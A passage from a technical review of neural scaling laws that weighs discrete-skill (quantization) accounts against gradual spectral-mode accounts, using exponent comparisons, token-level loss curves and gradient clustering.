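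**Reweighting.** Doubling the frequency of a skill halves the steps and data needed to learn it. Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasters could therefore predict when a model will gain an ability if they could estimate how often that ability helps with prediction. In the spectral case, changing the mix of examples can change the modes themselves. For two neighbouring pixels of equal variance, the strongest mode is the sum of their brightnesses. If the new mix makes one pixel vary more than the other, the strongest mode gives that pixel more weight.

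Reweighting could also change the exponent for separate skills. Suppose the training frequencies become proportional to k^−(1+α′), while the test keeps the natural frequencies. D examples then cover a number of skills proportional to D^(1/(1+α′)), and the test loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α′)). With α = 0.4, lowering α′ towards zero raises the exponent from 0.29 towards 0.40, because fewer examples repeat common skills. Ari Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests showing rare parts of the data more often for this purpose, but does not test it. *Effective Frontiers* suggests the opposite, pruning the data so that rare patterns make up less of it. By the formula above, pruning only the training set this way would lower the exponent on natural test data.

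Suppose that, averaged over many runs with different random seeds, a component is half learned. If it is an indivisible skill, half of the runs have learned it and half haven't, whereas in the linear model each run has learned the mode about halfway. Michaud and colleagues wanted several seeds at each model size because a sharp drop in one token's loss could be noise, and averaging over seeds might reveal gradual progress.

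### Why a sudden drop does not settle the matter

A plateau followed by a drop looks like strong evidence for discrete skills, but spectral modes can learn in the same way. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare two models whose inputs are independent normal variables, so that every example contains every mode. One model has a single adjustable coefficient v for each mode. The other has two layers, and its coefficient is the product of two adjustable numbers, a and b. If the correct coefficient is 1, training gives

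one layer: v(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

two layers: v(t) = 1/(1 + (1/v_0 − 1)·e^(−2λt))

where v_0 is the starting value and the two numbers start out equal. The two-layer formula is the same S-shaped curve that Nam, Fonseca and colleagues found for parity skills.

With one layer, the mode is 5 per cent learned at λt = 0.05 and 95 per cent learned at λt = 3.0, a 58-fold increase in training time. With two layers and v_0 = 0.001, it reaches these points at λt = 2.0 and λt = 4.9, a 2.5-fold increase. With v_0 = 0.000001, the increase is 1.5-fold. Smaller initial weights can therefore make the drop in loss arbitrarily sharp on a logarithmic time axis without any change in the data.

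The drop can also disappear if a starts out large and b small. Because a² − b² stays constant during training, a barely moves and the network only has to learn b, which it does almost as gradually as a one-layer model. Whether a component appears suddenly can therefore depend on the balance between the layers.

The network also doesn't need to have the modes built in, with a separate pair of numbers for each. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved the case of two full layers with small initial weights and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. In this case, the modes are the directions along which inputs and targets are most strongly correlated. The network learns these directions during training. The strength of each follows an S-shaped curve, and those with the strongest correlation are learned first.

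A better test is whether whole examples improve suddenly, and whether examples that need the same skill improve together. If an example depends on 100 modes that the network learns at different times, its loss falls gradually even if the network learns each mode abruptly. Separate skills can also improve gradually, as they would in the parity model with one parameter per skill instead of two. So the grouping of examples is better evidence of how the data is organised than the plateau, which mostly reflects how the network learns.

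Nam, Lee and colleagues argue that layers and power-law skill frequencies together make real networks learn in stages. They argue that skills then interfere so little with each other that a model with built-in skills describes these networks well. The parity experiments support this, but so far the argument extends to language models only by analogy.

### Comparing measured exponents

The difference for repeated data can be checked by comparing two exponents. If the exponent for parameters is α, the exponent for data should be α/(1+α) for separate skills and α for Gaussian-like modes. The table applies this check to three fits for language models. Brill quotes the values in the last row from *Chinchilla Scaling*, the reanalysis of Hoffmann and colleagues' data.

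| Fit | Parameters | Data, measured | Data, if skills | Data, if Gaussian modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.071 | 0.076 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 0.35 ± 0.02 | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit is closer to the prediction for skills. The reanalysis almost exactly matches the prediction for Gaussian modes and is about five standard errors away from the prediction for skills, if the quoted margins are independent standard errors. Which account the result favors depends on the fitting method, so it is weak evidence for either.

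Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for data is higher than both predictions. The predictions differ by only 0.005, because α and α/(1+α) are nearly equal when α is small, and a difference that small is hard to measure with a fit that leaves out the loss floor. The measured exponents imply that, for balanced scaling, model size should grow as D^1.25, faster than the data. With Gaussian modes it would grow in proportion to the data, and with separate skills it would grow more slowly, as D^(1/(1+α)).

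Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many more studies that Pablo Villalobos had compiled. In most of the measurements by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, the exponent was smaller for data than for parameters, as the quantization model predicts. But Michaud and colleagues judged the overall results "too messy to definitively support or contradict" the model. Some of the studies may have measured the effect of longer training instead of more data.

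This confusion matters because a language model that sees each text once gets more data only by taking more training steps or using larger batches. Both accounts then predict an exponent of α/(1+α). Hoffmann and colleagues trained on less text than their collection contained, so their exponents can't distinguish between the accounts. If the reanalysis is right, its exponent of 0.37 is higher than the 0.26 that both accounts predict for a single pass. It doesn't favour the Gaussian prediction, which applies to repeated passes.

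This conclusion doesn't follow for either account if networks use extra parameters inefficiently. If the number of learned components grows as N^γ, with γ below 1, the exponent for parameters becomes γ·α, while the exponent for data stays at α/(1+α). The reanalysis fits if α is 0.59 and γ is 0.6. But when γ is adjustable, the pair of exponents is a weak test, because the accounts then require only that the exponent for parameters be no larger than α. All three fits in the table meet this requirement.

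Kaplan and colleagues came closer to the required test. They trained on data subsets of fixed size and ended each run when the test loss stopped improving. But early stopping leaves weak modes unlearned, much as a ridge penalty does, so the spectral prediction could again be anywhere between α and α/(1+α). Early stopping also distorted the data exponents in the parity experiments, even though that task was designed around discrete skills.

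Training curves don't distinguish the two accounts any better. For Pythia, a family of language models trained on about 300 billion tokens, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for parameters after excluding the largest model, which didn't fit the trend. Both accounts then predict 0.077 for training steps, but the measured values were between 0.037 and 0.06. These fits also included no floor. The loss partway through a run also depends on the learning-rate schedule, and a small model's loss approaches a plateau. The curves may therefore be flatter than both accounts predict for reasons unrelated to skills or modes.

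### Clusters or a single surface

Brill tries to derive both kinds of scaling from one percolation model of data, in which each point on a grid is a possible input. Two neighbours are joined if the same function gives the right output for both. For example, two requests for a sonnet may call for the same function, while a request for computer code calls for a different one.

The model's two main assumptions are that different contexts need different functions and that the format of the input has no systematic relation to the structure of the task. The second assumption allows Brill to treat the joins as random. The scaling behaviour depends on the share of neighbouring pairs that are joined. Below a critical share, the data consists of separate clusters, which act as quanta. Above it, one giant cluster dominates, and scaling follows Sharma and Kaplan's manifold theory.

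At the critical share, in six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size s is proportional to s^(−5/2), and each cluster has an internal dimension of 4. Brill derives that the size of the cluster of rank k is proportional to k^−2, so α = 1. This would be important because α is a free parameter in the quantization model.

However, the step from sizes to ranks is questionable. Brill sets a cluster's rank proportional to the share of points in clusters at least as large, which falls as s^(−1/2). If each cluster is counted once instead, the number of clusters at least as large as s falls as s^(−3/2), so the size of the kth largest cluster would be proportional to k^(−2/3). The sum of these sizes grows without limit as more clusters are included, so they don't correspond to any α above zero. Drawing clusters with a probability proportional to their size does give α = 1, but there is no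 clear reason in the model to rank them that way.

Given a value of α, the model determines how a learner should divide its capacity among clusters. Each unit should go where it reduces the loss most. The error on one cluster falls as a power of the capacity assigned to it, with an exponent of c/4. Here c is 2 if the learner fits a constant value in each small region, and 4 if it fits sloping pieces, as networks with rectified linear units do. With α = 1 and c = 4, a learner with 1,000 units of capacity would spread them over about 190 clusters. The largest cluster would get about 190 units and the tenth largest about 19.

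The total loss follows whichever is slower, reaching new clusters or fitting those already reached. If clusters are easy to fit, reaching new ones is slower, and the exponents are α for parameters and α/(1+α) for data, as in the quantization model. If clusters are hard to fit, the exponent is c/4 for both parameters and data. When α = 1, networks with rectified linear units are on the boundary between the two cases for parameters, because c/4 is also 1.

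Brill therefore concludes that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. A token that depends on just one quantum may have a smooth loss curve, because the network keeps refining that quantum after starting to learn it. On this view, each quantum affects few examples but the network learns it gradually, two features that usually belong to different accounts. If Brill is right, smooth loss curves for single tokens would not rule out separate skills.

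The tests of the model used simulated data and nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts from the closest training example. Over 50 simulated datasets, the loss curves matched the predictions well. But the learner received the full map of every cluster and each point's cluster label, so the experiment didn't test whether a neural network would find the clusters. It also couldn't check the disputed ranking step, because the simulation grew each cluster outwards from a starting point, which makes large clusters more likely in proportion to their size and so builds in the ranking.

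For language models, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.5, higher than the 0.28 or 0.37 measured from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. Brill takes this as a sign that models could learn more efficiently from data. The theory predicts a parameter exponent of 1 if capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, but 0.39 if it is proportional to the network's width. The measured value of 0.35 is little help in testing the theory until someone establishes which proportionality is right. The theory also makes no prediction for single-pass training.

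### A common frontier

*Effective Frontiers* reaches a unified account by leaving open how a network learns each pattern. It writes the excess loss as Σ p_k·q_k, where p_k is the frequency of pattern k and q_k is the share of that pattern's error that remains. More common patterns have a smaller q_k. The frontier is the rank k* that separates mostly learned patterns from mostly unlearned ones. The excess loss is proportional to k*^−α, so deriving a scaling law only requires working out how fast each resource moves the frontier.

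For parameters, *Effective Frontiers* assumes k* grows as N^γ. For data, it takes q_k to be the probability that pattern k is missing from the training set, which gives Hutter's exponent, α/(1+α). For training steps, it assumes the error on a pattern shrinks at a rate proportional to p_k^s, which gives an exponent of α/(s·(1+α)). Setting s to 1 gives α/(1+α), the result that the skill and spectral accounts share.

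The paper defines the frontier as sharp, meaning that the transition's width becomes negligible compared with k*. But in its own formulas, the transition doesn't narrow relative to k* as the dataset grows, and it stays as wide as the one between learned and unlearned modes in linear regression. The exponents are still correct, and the paper proves for training steps that the shape of the transition affects only the height of the loss curve.

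The shape of q_k doesn't affect the exponent, so the same argument covers skills learned suddenly and modes learned gradually, and a successful fit can't distinguish them. The treatment of data is less general, because the probability that a pattern is missing matters only if an example can lack that pattern entirely. Gaussian-like data doesn't fit this assumption because every example contains every mode.

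In the experiments, a network had to reproduce whichever of 1,000 tokens it received. For α from 0.3 to 1.1, the measured exponents for data differed from the predictions by only 0.015 on average. But the tokens had nothing in common, so learning one hardly helped the network learn another, and the task closely resembled Hutter's lookup table. The agreement therefore confirms the arithmetic more than it explains how language models scale.

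The value of s is less certain. *Effective Frontiers* derives s ≥ 2 for deep linear networks and reports a measured value of about 2.03 in one experiment, though estimates from the loss curves ranged from 1.65 to 2.49. Michaud and colleagues' parity networks had s = 0.81, and Nam, Fonseca and colleagues' transformer was consistent with s = 1. So s seems to depend on the task and the training method. With α = 0.4, raising s from 1 to 2 would halve the exponent for training steps, from 0.29 to 0.14.

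The paper also claims to reconcile Kaplan and colleagues' advice on dividing compute with Hoffmann and colleagues'. It assumes that the scarcest resource determines the loss. When data is plentiful, the best model size then depends on balancing parameters against training steps, which the paper equates with Kaplan and colleagues' advice. When data is limited, it depends on balancing parameters against examples, which the paper equates with Hoffmann and colleagues'.

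This explanation doesn't fit the numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues' equal split requires γ = 1/(1+α). With that value and s = 2, the formula for plentiful data gives a model about 2.2 times larger for ten times the compute, whatever the value of α. Kaplan and colleagues recommended one 5.5 times larger. Matching their figure would require s to be about 0.35, well below every measured value.

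## Are single tokens learned in steps?

Losses on single tokens might distinguish the two accounts, which the average loss can't do. If a token depends on one indivisible skill, its loss should drop suddenly and only once. Researchers have looked for such drops by comparing models of different sizes on the same tokens, and by tracking one model's losses through training.

### Ten million tokens, seven models

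In 2023, Michaud and colleagues measured the losses of seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. The most common losses were close to zero, and larger models had more of these near-zero losses. But most of the mean loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats), to which the model had given a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000.

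In the simplest quantization model, every token has one of two losses, depending on whether the network has learned the relevant quantum. The distribution of losses should then have two peaks, but the measured distribution did not. This rules out the two-value version but is weaker evidence against discrete learning in general. Some continuations of a text are nearly certain and others have many plausible alternatives, so tokens would have many different losses even if the network learned each of them in one step.

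Michaud and colleagues plotted the loss on single tokens against model size. For a few tokens, the loss dropped at one particular size. They called these tokens monogenic, after traits such as cystic fibrosis that depend on one gene, because a single quantum would explain the drop. Most tokens improved at several sizes, which they interpreted as a sign that these tokens are polygenic, or dependent on several quanta.

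Both labels assume that quanta exist, so "polygenic" describes a smooth curve without explaining it.

The sharp drops could also be noise, because each model size had only one training run. Among 10 million tokens, a coincidence with a probability of one in 10,000 happens about 1,000 times, so a search for sharp drops will find some that are only noise. Each model was on average about 2.6 times the size of the next smaller one, so a drop between two neighbouring models could be abrupt or spread over most of that gap.

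### What several skills behind one token would look like

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) tested the expected shapes on tasks with known parts. They first trained a network on 64 separate two-bit parity tasks. As in Michaud and colleagues' parity experiment, sudden drops on single tasks added up to a smooth average. The drop in the average was 22.6 times as broad as the drop in the median task.

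They then trained a network on 32 tasks that each combined two parities, one private to the task and one shared by all of them. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only the private parity can always predict the answer when that parity is 0, but can do no better than chance when it is 1, so its average loss is half a bit. The loss on one of these tasks fell in steps, as the loss on a polygenic token should. It paused near half a bit, then dropped to almost zero once the network learned the shared parity.

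However, one clean drop in a token's loss doesn't prove that the token depends on only one skill. If it depends on several skills that only help together, its loss will stay level until the network learns the last one. In the three-bit parity tasks of Michaud and colleagues, for example, knowing two bits doesn't help predict the parity without the third.

### A sigmoid for every token

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues for a much stronger conclusion, that networks learn tokens in steps and that the timing of these steps determines the shape of the average loss. The evidence comes from more than 110 training runs on a mix of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, with losses measured along three axes.

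| Axis | Model size | Training data | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens | 1, plus 2 repeats |
| Data | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion tokens | 50 |
| Model size | About 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion tokens | 60 |

The largest models therefore saw only 10 billion tokens, and the longest run used a model of moderate size.

Repeated runs address the problem of noise in the Pythia curves. Across three runs with different random seeds, the loss on the same token dropped at a similar time and in a similar way. But Wang and colleagues showed this only for representative tokens and didn't report how often it holds.

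To each token's loss they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with four constants:

ℓ(a) = ℓ_end + Δ·[1 − σ(s·(a − m))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the position on the scaling axis, such as the training step. The loss starts near ℓ_end + Δ and ends near ℓ_end, so Δ is the size of the drop. The learning time m is the centre of the drop, and s is its steepness. The middle 80 per cent of the drop spans 4.4/s on the scaling axis.

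The rate at which this curve falls is a single bump, which Wang and colleagues call a learning pulse. It peaks at m, and the area under it is Δ. The average loss falls at a rate equal to the average of all tokens' pulses. To separate the timing of the pulses from their shape, they centred every pulse at zero and averaged them to get a typical pulse, g. They also counted how many tokens had each learning time, and they call this distribution, p, the learning-time spectrum, although it has nothing to do with eigenvalues.

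If all tokens share the pulse g, the average loss L falls at the rate

−dL/da ≈ Σ p(m)·g(a − m)

The sum is a convolution. It adds up copies of g, one placed at each learning time and scaled by the share of tokens that the network learns then.

On all three axes, p was roughly a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer later. The average of the fitted sigmoids closely followed the measured loss, and the convolution closely followed the rate at which the loss fell. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on a 19-million-parameter model with four combinations of training data and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The convolution explained 95.5 to 98.8 per cent of the variation in the rate at which the loss fell.

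The model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages earliest and those from code last. It learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens predictable from a few preceding words before those that needed a long context. This order would follow from either account.

### How much follows from the fit?

Some of the agreement follows from the mathematics alone. Small steps can add up to any falling curve, so a set of steps that gives the right average is weak evidence about individual tokens. The exact shape of g also hardly matters, because if the pulses are narrow compared with the range over which p changes, the convolution is close to p multiplied by the average drop.

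However, Wang and colleagues measured the steps token by token rather than choosing them to match the average. Counting how many tokens were learned at each time reproduced the rate at which the average loss fell. The count would not have matched if the loss on tokens learned late had typically dropped by much more or much less than the loss on those learned early. So the main empirical result is that progress slows because the model learns fewer tokens as training continues, not because it gains less from each.

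There is less evidence that single tokens follow sigmoids. The percentages for the 19-million-parameter model measure how well the method reproduces the average. For real text, Wang and colleagues didn't report the typical error of the fit to a single token, or how many tokens had no clear drop. They chose the 50 real curves in their appendix because the signal was strong. Excluded tokens could matter a lot, since in one of their synthetic comparisons only 5,955 of 10,000 examples had a measurable learning time in both runs. They have released their code and the losses of a million tokens, so other researchers can measure the typical error and count the tokens with no clear drop.

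The typical drop is also modest, with a median Δ of about 0.8 (presumably in nats), which raises the probability of the correct token by a factor of about 2.3. A rise from 10 to 23 per cent, for example, is an improvement, but it is hard to call the token unlearned before the drop and learned after it.

Fitting a single sigmoid also assumes a single event. Suppose that a token's loss falls by 1 nat at step 20,000 and by another nat at step 60,000 of an 80,000-step run. The best-fitting sigmoid is then broad and centred at step 40,000, when the loss isn't changing. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they used the sigmoid as a simple way to extract the main event from noisy data, not as an exact law. But we can't use the fit to determine how many events there were.

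Aligning the curves creates a similar problem. Lining up many curves of pure noise at their steepest falls and averaging them will produce a sharp drop in the middle. A safer method would take each token's learning time from one run and look for the drop in a second run with a different seed.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data. They trained a network to evaluate arithmetic expressions of up to ten levels of difficulty, where each answer was one of 23 numbers. When all the levels were equally common, the average loss fell in nearly a straight line on linear axes instead of following a power law. The sigmoids reproduced this curve, and they also worked when harder expressions were rarer. The experiment shows that the mix of difficulties can determine the shape of the average curve. But the loss on these answers did drop from the level of guessing to nearly zero, and the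 study has no control that applies the method to noisy curves that fall gradually.

Even if every token has one clean drop, the learning-time spectrum doesn't explain the exponent of the scaling law, because Wang and colleagues calculated the spectrum from the same losses it is supposed to explain. They suggested that the power law comes from the structure of language, where simple patterns combine into more specific ones. If each level has 10 times as many patterns as the one below, and each pattern is 25 times rarer, then frequencies fall with rank as a power law with α = 0.4. They did not measure these ratios, so their argument makes a power law plausible but doesn't predict its exponent.

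### Do later drops take longer?

The convolution is exact only if all pulses have the same width in training steps, but simple versions of both accounts predict wider pulses for skills or modes learned later. If progress on a skill or mode depends only on its strength multiplied by training time, one learned ten times later also takes ten times as long to learn. In the exact model of Nam and colleagues, with a starting strength of 0.001, a skill that is half learned at step 10,000 goes from 5 to 95 per cent of full strength over about 8,500 steps, while one that is half learned at step 100,000 takes about 85,000 steps. When modes decay exponentially, as in linear regression, the width grows in the same proportion, but there is no plateau before the drop.

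Wang and colleagues found no such widening. They sorted tokens into 40 groups by learning time, and the average pulses of the groups looked almost the same. In the arithmetic experiment, the steepness of a drop was not strongly related to its learning time. If constant width is confirmed, it is more surprising than the match with the average loss, because it contradicts the simplest models on both sides. The network may need to learn other skills before it can learn many of the tokens, and then learn those tokens quickly. The optimiser, Adam, may also contribute, since it enlarges the updates of parameters whose gradients are small.

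The measurements aren't precise enough to settle whether later drops are wider. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues found that a single shared shape accounted for about 86 per cent of the aligned pulses, measured by squared size, but bell-shaped pulses with widths spread evenly on a log scale over a factor of ten would give about the same figure. They also found that the average pulses of seven kinds of text were nearly identical, but each average mixes tokens from all stages of training, so the comparison can't show whether later drops are wider. Noise could produce constant widths too. If a sigmoid is fitted to a random dip between two checkpoints (saved copies of the model), its width depends on how far apart the checkpoints are, at any stage of training.

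The scaling exponent would be the same in either case, as it was for modes in linear regression, so only the fits to single tokens can show how the widths behave.

### Changing the training mix

Wang and colleagues also used learning times to adjust a model's training data. They used a 290-million-parameter reference model to estimate learning times for a billion tokens, then ranked text samples by the share of their tokens learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. In a new run starting from step 2,000, they showed the model high-ranked samples more often and low-ranked ones less often. Its validation loss fell 11 per cent faster than with the original mix.

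Learning times therefore contain useful information about what a model is ready to learn. The result doesn't depend on sudden learning, though. Even if every token improved gradually, it would still make sense to train more on the samples that are improving fastest. Wang and colleagues got almost the same gain in a second experiment, which fitted a power law to the loss on each sample instead of a sigmoid to the loss on each token. That method predicted which samples would improve most at each stage, and it made training about 1.12 times as fast.

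They reported no error bars for either result. The new mix in the first experiment also had a higher loss floor on its own training data, so a faster fall in loss over a few thousand steps may not lead to a better final model.

The gains were much larger on arithmetic. When Wang and colleagues moved ten percentage points of the training mix to examples that the model was about to learn, the model reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. It learned examples earlier, but its drops in loss were no steeper, whereas in the exact model of Nam and colleagues, a skill learned earlier also has a steeper drop. This is a second sign that the timing and speed of a drop are less closely linked in transformers than in that model.

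### One drop or several?

The Pythia curves mostly improve at several model sizes, whereas Wang and colleagues describe one dominant drop per token. Some of this difference comes from the sigmoid, which can fit only one drop and leaves smaller ones in the error. The range of model sizes also matters, because the largest Pythia model has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, while the models of Wang and colleagues differ only 12-fold in computation per token. If drops are spread evenly on a log scale, a token that improves at two or three sizes in Pythia would show about one drop over the narrower range. The two sets of curves may therefore be compatible.

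*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* conflicts more directly with the sigmoid picture. It tracked the losses of individual tokens in OLMo-2, an open language model, across several amounts of training data. The curves were noisy and varied widely, with no obvious shared form, but power laws fitted a substantial fraction of them well. A clean power law appeared only after averaging over many tokens. Wang and colleagues had rejected the idea that single tokens follow power laws, but they judged this by the appearance of representative curves.

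Both groups could be describing similar data, since a sigmoid and a power law may fit a noisy curve about equally well over a limited range. A fair test would fit one sigmoid, two sigmoids and a power law to some of the checkpoints and compare their predictions for the rest, as Caballero and colleagues did for average loss. Neither study reports such a comparison.

*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* describes models learning short word sequences early in training, followed by "gradual refinement" of their predictions for rarer ones. Wang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that a token's learning curve is similar from run to run. Repeated runs can rule out noise without showing that learning is discrete, because a gradual curve can also be reproducible.

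The loss function itself could also produce a power law. Language models use softmax to turn each token's score into a probability. When the correct token's score exceeds all the others by a large margin z, the loss is about e^(−z). In a simple model, gradient descent then raises z at a rate proportional to e^(−z), so e^z grows in proportion to training time t and the loss falls as 1/t. A sigmoid levels off much faster, so it would not capture this slow decline.

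*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) attributes the scaling of loss with training time to a related effect. It derives an exponent of 1/3 from softmax and the usual loss function when the correct probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens, and finds the same exponent in Pythia's training runs. Michaud and colleagues measured much smaller exponents for Pythia, but they fitted the curves without a floor on the loss. If the 1/3 law is right, loss could follow a power law in training time without any power law in learning times, though this would not explain scaling with model size.

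### Breakthroughs inside a smooth curve

A token's loss could fall smoothly and still be the sum of several sudden improvements. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for these by splitting each token's loss into parts. Training moves all of a network's parameters at once, and this movement can be divided into movements along separate directions, just as a walk north-east can be divided into a northward part and an eastward part. For a small movement, the effect of one direction on a token's loss is roughly the distance moved in that direction multiplied by the slope of the loss along it. Kangaslahti and colleagues added a small correction for curvature and summed these effects over training to get one curve per token for each direction. They then grouped tokens with similar curves.

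For the directions, they used those along which the average loss curved most strongly at successive checkpoints. These are eigenvectors of the Hessian.

They first tested the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. The total losses were enough to separate the digits of the answer, because the network learned different digit positions at different times. Those losses did not reveal carrying, the skill of adding 1 from the previous column. The table compares ways of splitting the loss. A late breakthrough is one after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

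| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss on each token | 51% | 0% |
| Split by single parameters | 79% | 1.9% |
| Split by random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| Split by high-curvature directions | 97% | 35.5% |

They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained cases where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some groups changed suddenly along one direction while the total loss on the same tokens fell smoothly. When they grouped tokens by total loss instead, sudden changes appeared only very early in training. Michaud and colleagues needed this kind of pattern to explain smooth token curves as polygenic.

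The LessWrong post *stagewise development in neural networks* reports that two other measurements divide the training of a small two-layer language model into distinct stages, many of which aren't visible in its loss. One measures how broad the region of low loss around the current parameters is, and the other tracks changes in the model's outputs. These stages describe the network as a whole, so they don't show whether it learns each token in steps.

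The 35.5 per cent figure relies on a weak definition of "breakthrough". Kangaslahti and colleagues used the moment when a curve's slope changes most. Even a gently bending curve has such a moment, so the figure reflects how late the main bend comes, not how sharp it is. They also excluded tokens whose loss rose along a given direction, on average 47 per cent of tokens in arithmetic and 53 per cent in English. This makes sense if the direction is irrelevant to those tokens, but it also hides changes that cancel out in the total. In one English example, one group's loss rose while another's fell.

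Carrying showed up fairly clearly even with random directions, but late breakthroughs were rare unless the directions had high curvature. The method can therefore find groups of tokens that improve together, but how sudden the improvement looks depends partly on which directions the researcher chooses. Sudden progress along an eigenvector doesn't favour the skill account, because spectral modes in a layered network can also follow S-shaped curves.

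## Can the skills be found inside a network, and are they independent?

Loss curves give only indirect evidence of separate skills. Some researchers have instead looked inside trained networks for the mechanisms behind particular predictions. Others have tested whether networks learn skills in order of frequency, as the quantization model assumes, or whether some skills can be learned only after others.

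### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues developed Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), which groups tokens by how a model predicts them. The gradient of the loss on one token has a number for each parameter, giving how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. If a model uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, the parameters in that mechanism should affect both losses in similar ways, so the two gradients should point in similar directions. But if it uses different mechanisms, the gradients should have little in common.

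They applied QDG to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embedding layers. The method has five steps:

1. Choose 10,000 tokens on which the model's loss is below 0.1 nats, which means that it gives the correct token a probability above 90 per cent. Leave out tokens that complete a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, since the model could simply copy them.
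2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on each token, using only the parameters in the attention and feed-forward layers.
3. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts.
4. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients and convert it to a similarity between 0 (opposite directions) and 1 (the same direction). Perpendicular gradients score one half.
5. Apply spectral clustering. This treats the similarities as links of different strengths, uses eigenvectors to give each token a position, and groups tokens with nearby positions. The researcher chooses the number of groups, which was 400 for the published examples.

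Many but not all of the clusters had a recognisable theme. In one, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers. In a second small model, trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained commas after phrases such as "a few moments later".

Most of the Pythia clusters involved predicting the same token each time, usually for a coherent reason. These clusters are weaker evidence because examples with the same correct answer push the network's output in the same direction, so their gradients can be similar even if the network uses different mechanisms to reach that answer. The number-sequence cluster is better evidence because its correct answers were different numbers.

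### What the cluster sizes can show

If each cluster is a quantum, the cluster sizes should follow the same Zipf distribution as the quanta. The parameter-scaling exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia implies a slope of −1.083 on a log-log plot of cluster size against rank. They repeated the clustering with many different numbers of clusters and fitted a line to the outer edge of the resulting curves between ranks 100 and 1,000, which gave a slope of about −1.24. They estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is compatible with the prediction.

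This is a weak test. The measured slope of −1.24 ± 0.2 is consistent with any α between 0.04 and 0.44, which includes both Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 and Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34. The predicted slope also depends on fitting Pythia's losses without a floor. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent, which comes from a fit with a floor, would predict −1.34, slightly closer to the measured slope. The clusters are also small, averaging ten tokens each (10,000 tokens in 1,000 clusters), so a few misplaced tokens can change a cluster's size considerably.

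QDG also gave the wrong slope on a task with a known answer. When Michaud and colleagues applied it to a network trained on their 500 parity subtasks, tokens from the same subtask did have more similar gradients on average, but the cluster sizes had a slope of about −1.1 instead of the true −1.4. This error of 0.3 is larger than the gap between prediction and measurement for Pythia. If the method flattened Pythia's slope by the same amount, the true slope would be about −1.5, far from the prediction. Nobody knows whether the error carries over, so the agreement for Pythia may be a coincidence.

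### Clusters and eigenmodes

The matrix that QDG clusters is closely related to the eNTK. For a network with a single output f, the loss gradient on input x_i is r_i·∇f(x_i), where r_i is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The dot product of two loss gradients is therefore r_i·r_j·K(x_i, x_j), where K is the eNTK. Dividing each gradient by its length removes the sizes of r_i and r_j, which leaves

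±K(x_i, x_j)/√(K(x_i, x_i)·K(x_j, x_j))

The sign is positive if both outputs need to move in the same direction. A language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary, so r_i becomes a list of numbers that weight the outputs. The relation is otherwise the same.

Suppose that 100 tokens fall into groups of 50, 30 and 20, with identical gradients within each group and perpendicular gradients between groups. The matrix of cosines between the tokens' gradients has three nonzero eigenvalues, 50, 30 and 20, and each corresponding eigenvector is nonzero only on the tokens of one group. In this ideal case, the skills are the eigenmodes, just as skill frequencies were eigenvalues when every example belonged to one skill.

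Real gradients overlap, so an eigenvector gives many tokens different weights, while clustering puts each token in exactly one group. Michaud and colleagues' plot of part of the similarity matrix has visible blocks, but they note that some clusters are less distinct. Clusters and eigenmodes are two ways of summarising much the same data, and finding sensible clusters doesn't show that a model's knowledge is divided into separate units.

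### Recovering units from a training run

Minniti and colleagues compared the two kinds of summary more directly. They trained a small transformer on only 300 different numbers to write numbers in English, so that it turns 346 into "three hundred forty six". At each stage of training, they calculated how much the next update would reduce the loss on each prediction, which depends on how closely that prediction's gradient matches the average gradient. For each of the three layers, this gave them a table of loss reductions by prediction and training stage.

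They then approximated the tables with 13 candidate quanta. Each candidate has a list marking which predictions it helps and a curve showing when it helps. On held-out predictions, the candidates accounted for 45 to 53 per cent of the squared variation, depending on the layer. A standard decomposition into the same number of modes, which allows weights of any size and sign, accounted for 75 to 79 per cent.

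The looser method has an advantage because it can represent updates that make a prediction worse, and these made up about a fifth of the total effect by size. So the gap doesn't prove that learning is gradual. But on a task with simple, known rules, a description in on-off units still missed about half the variation.

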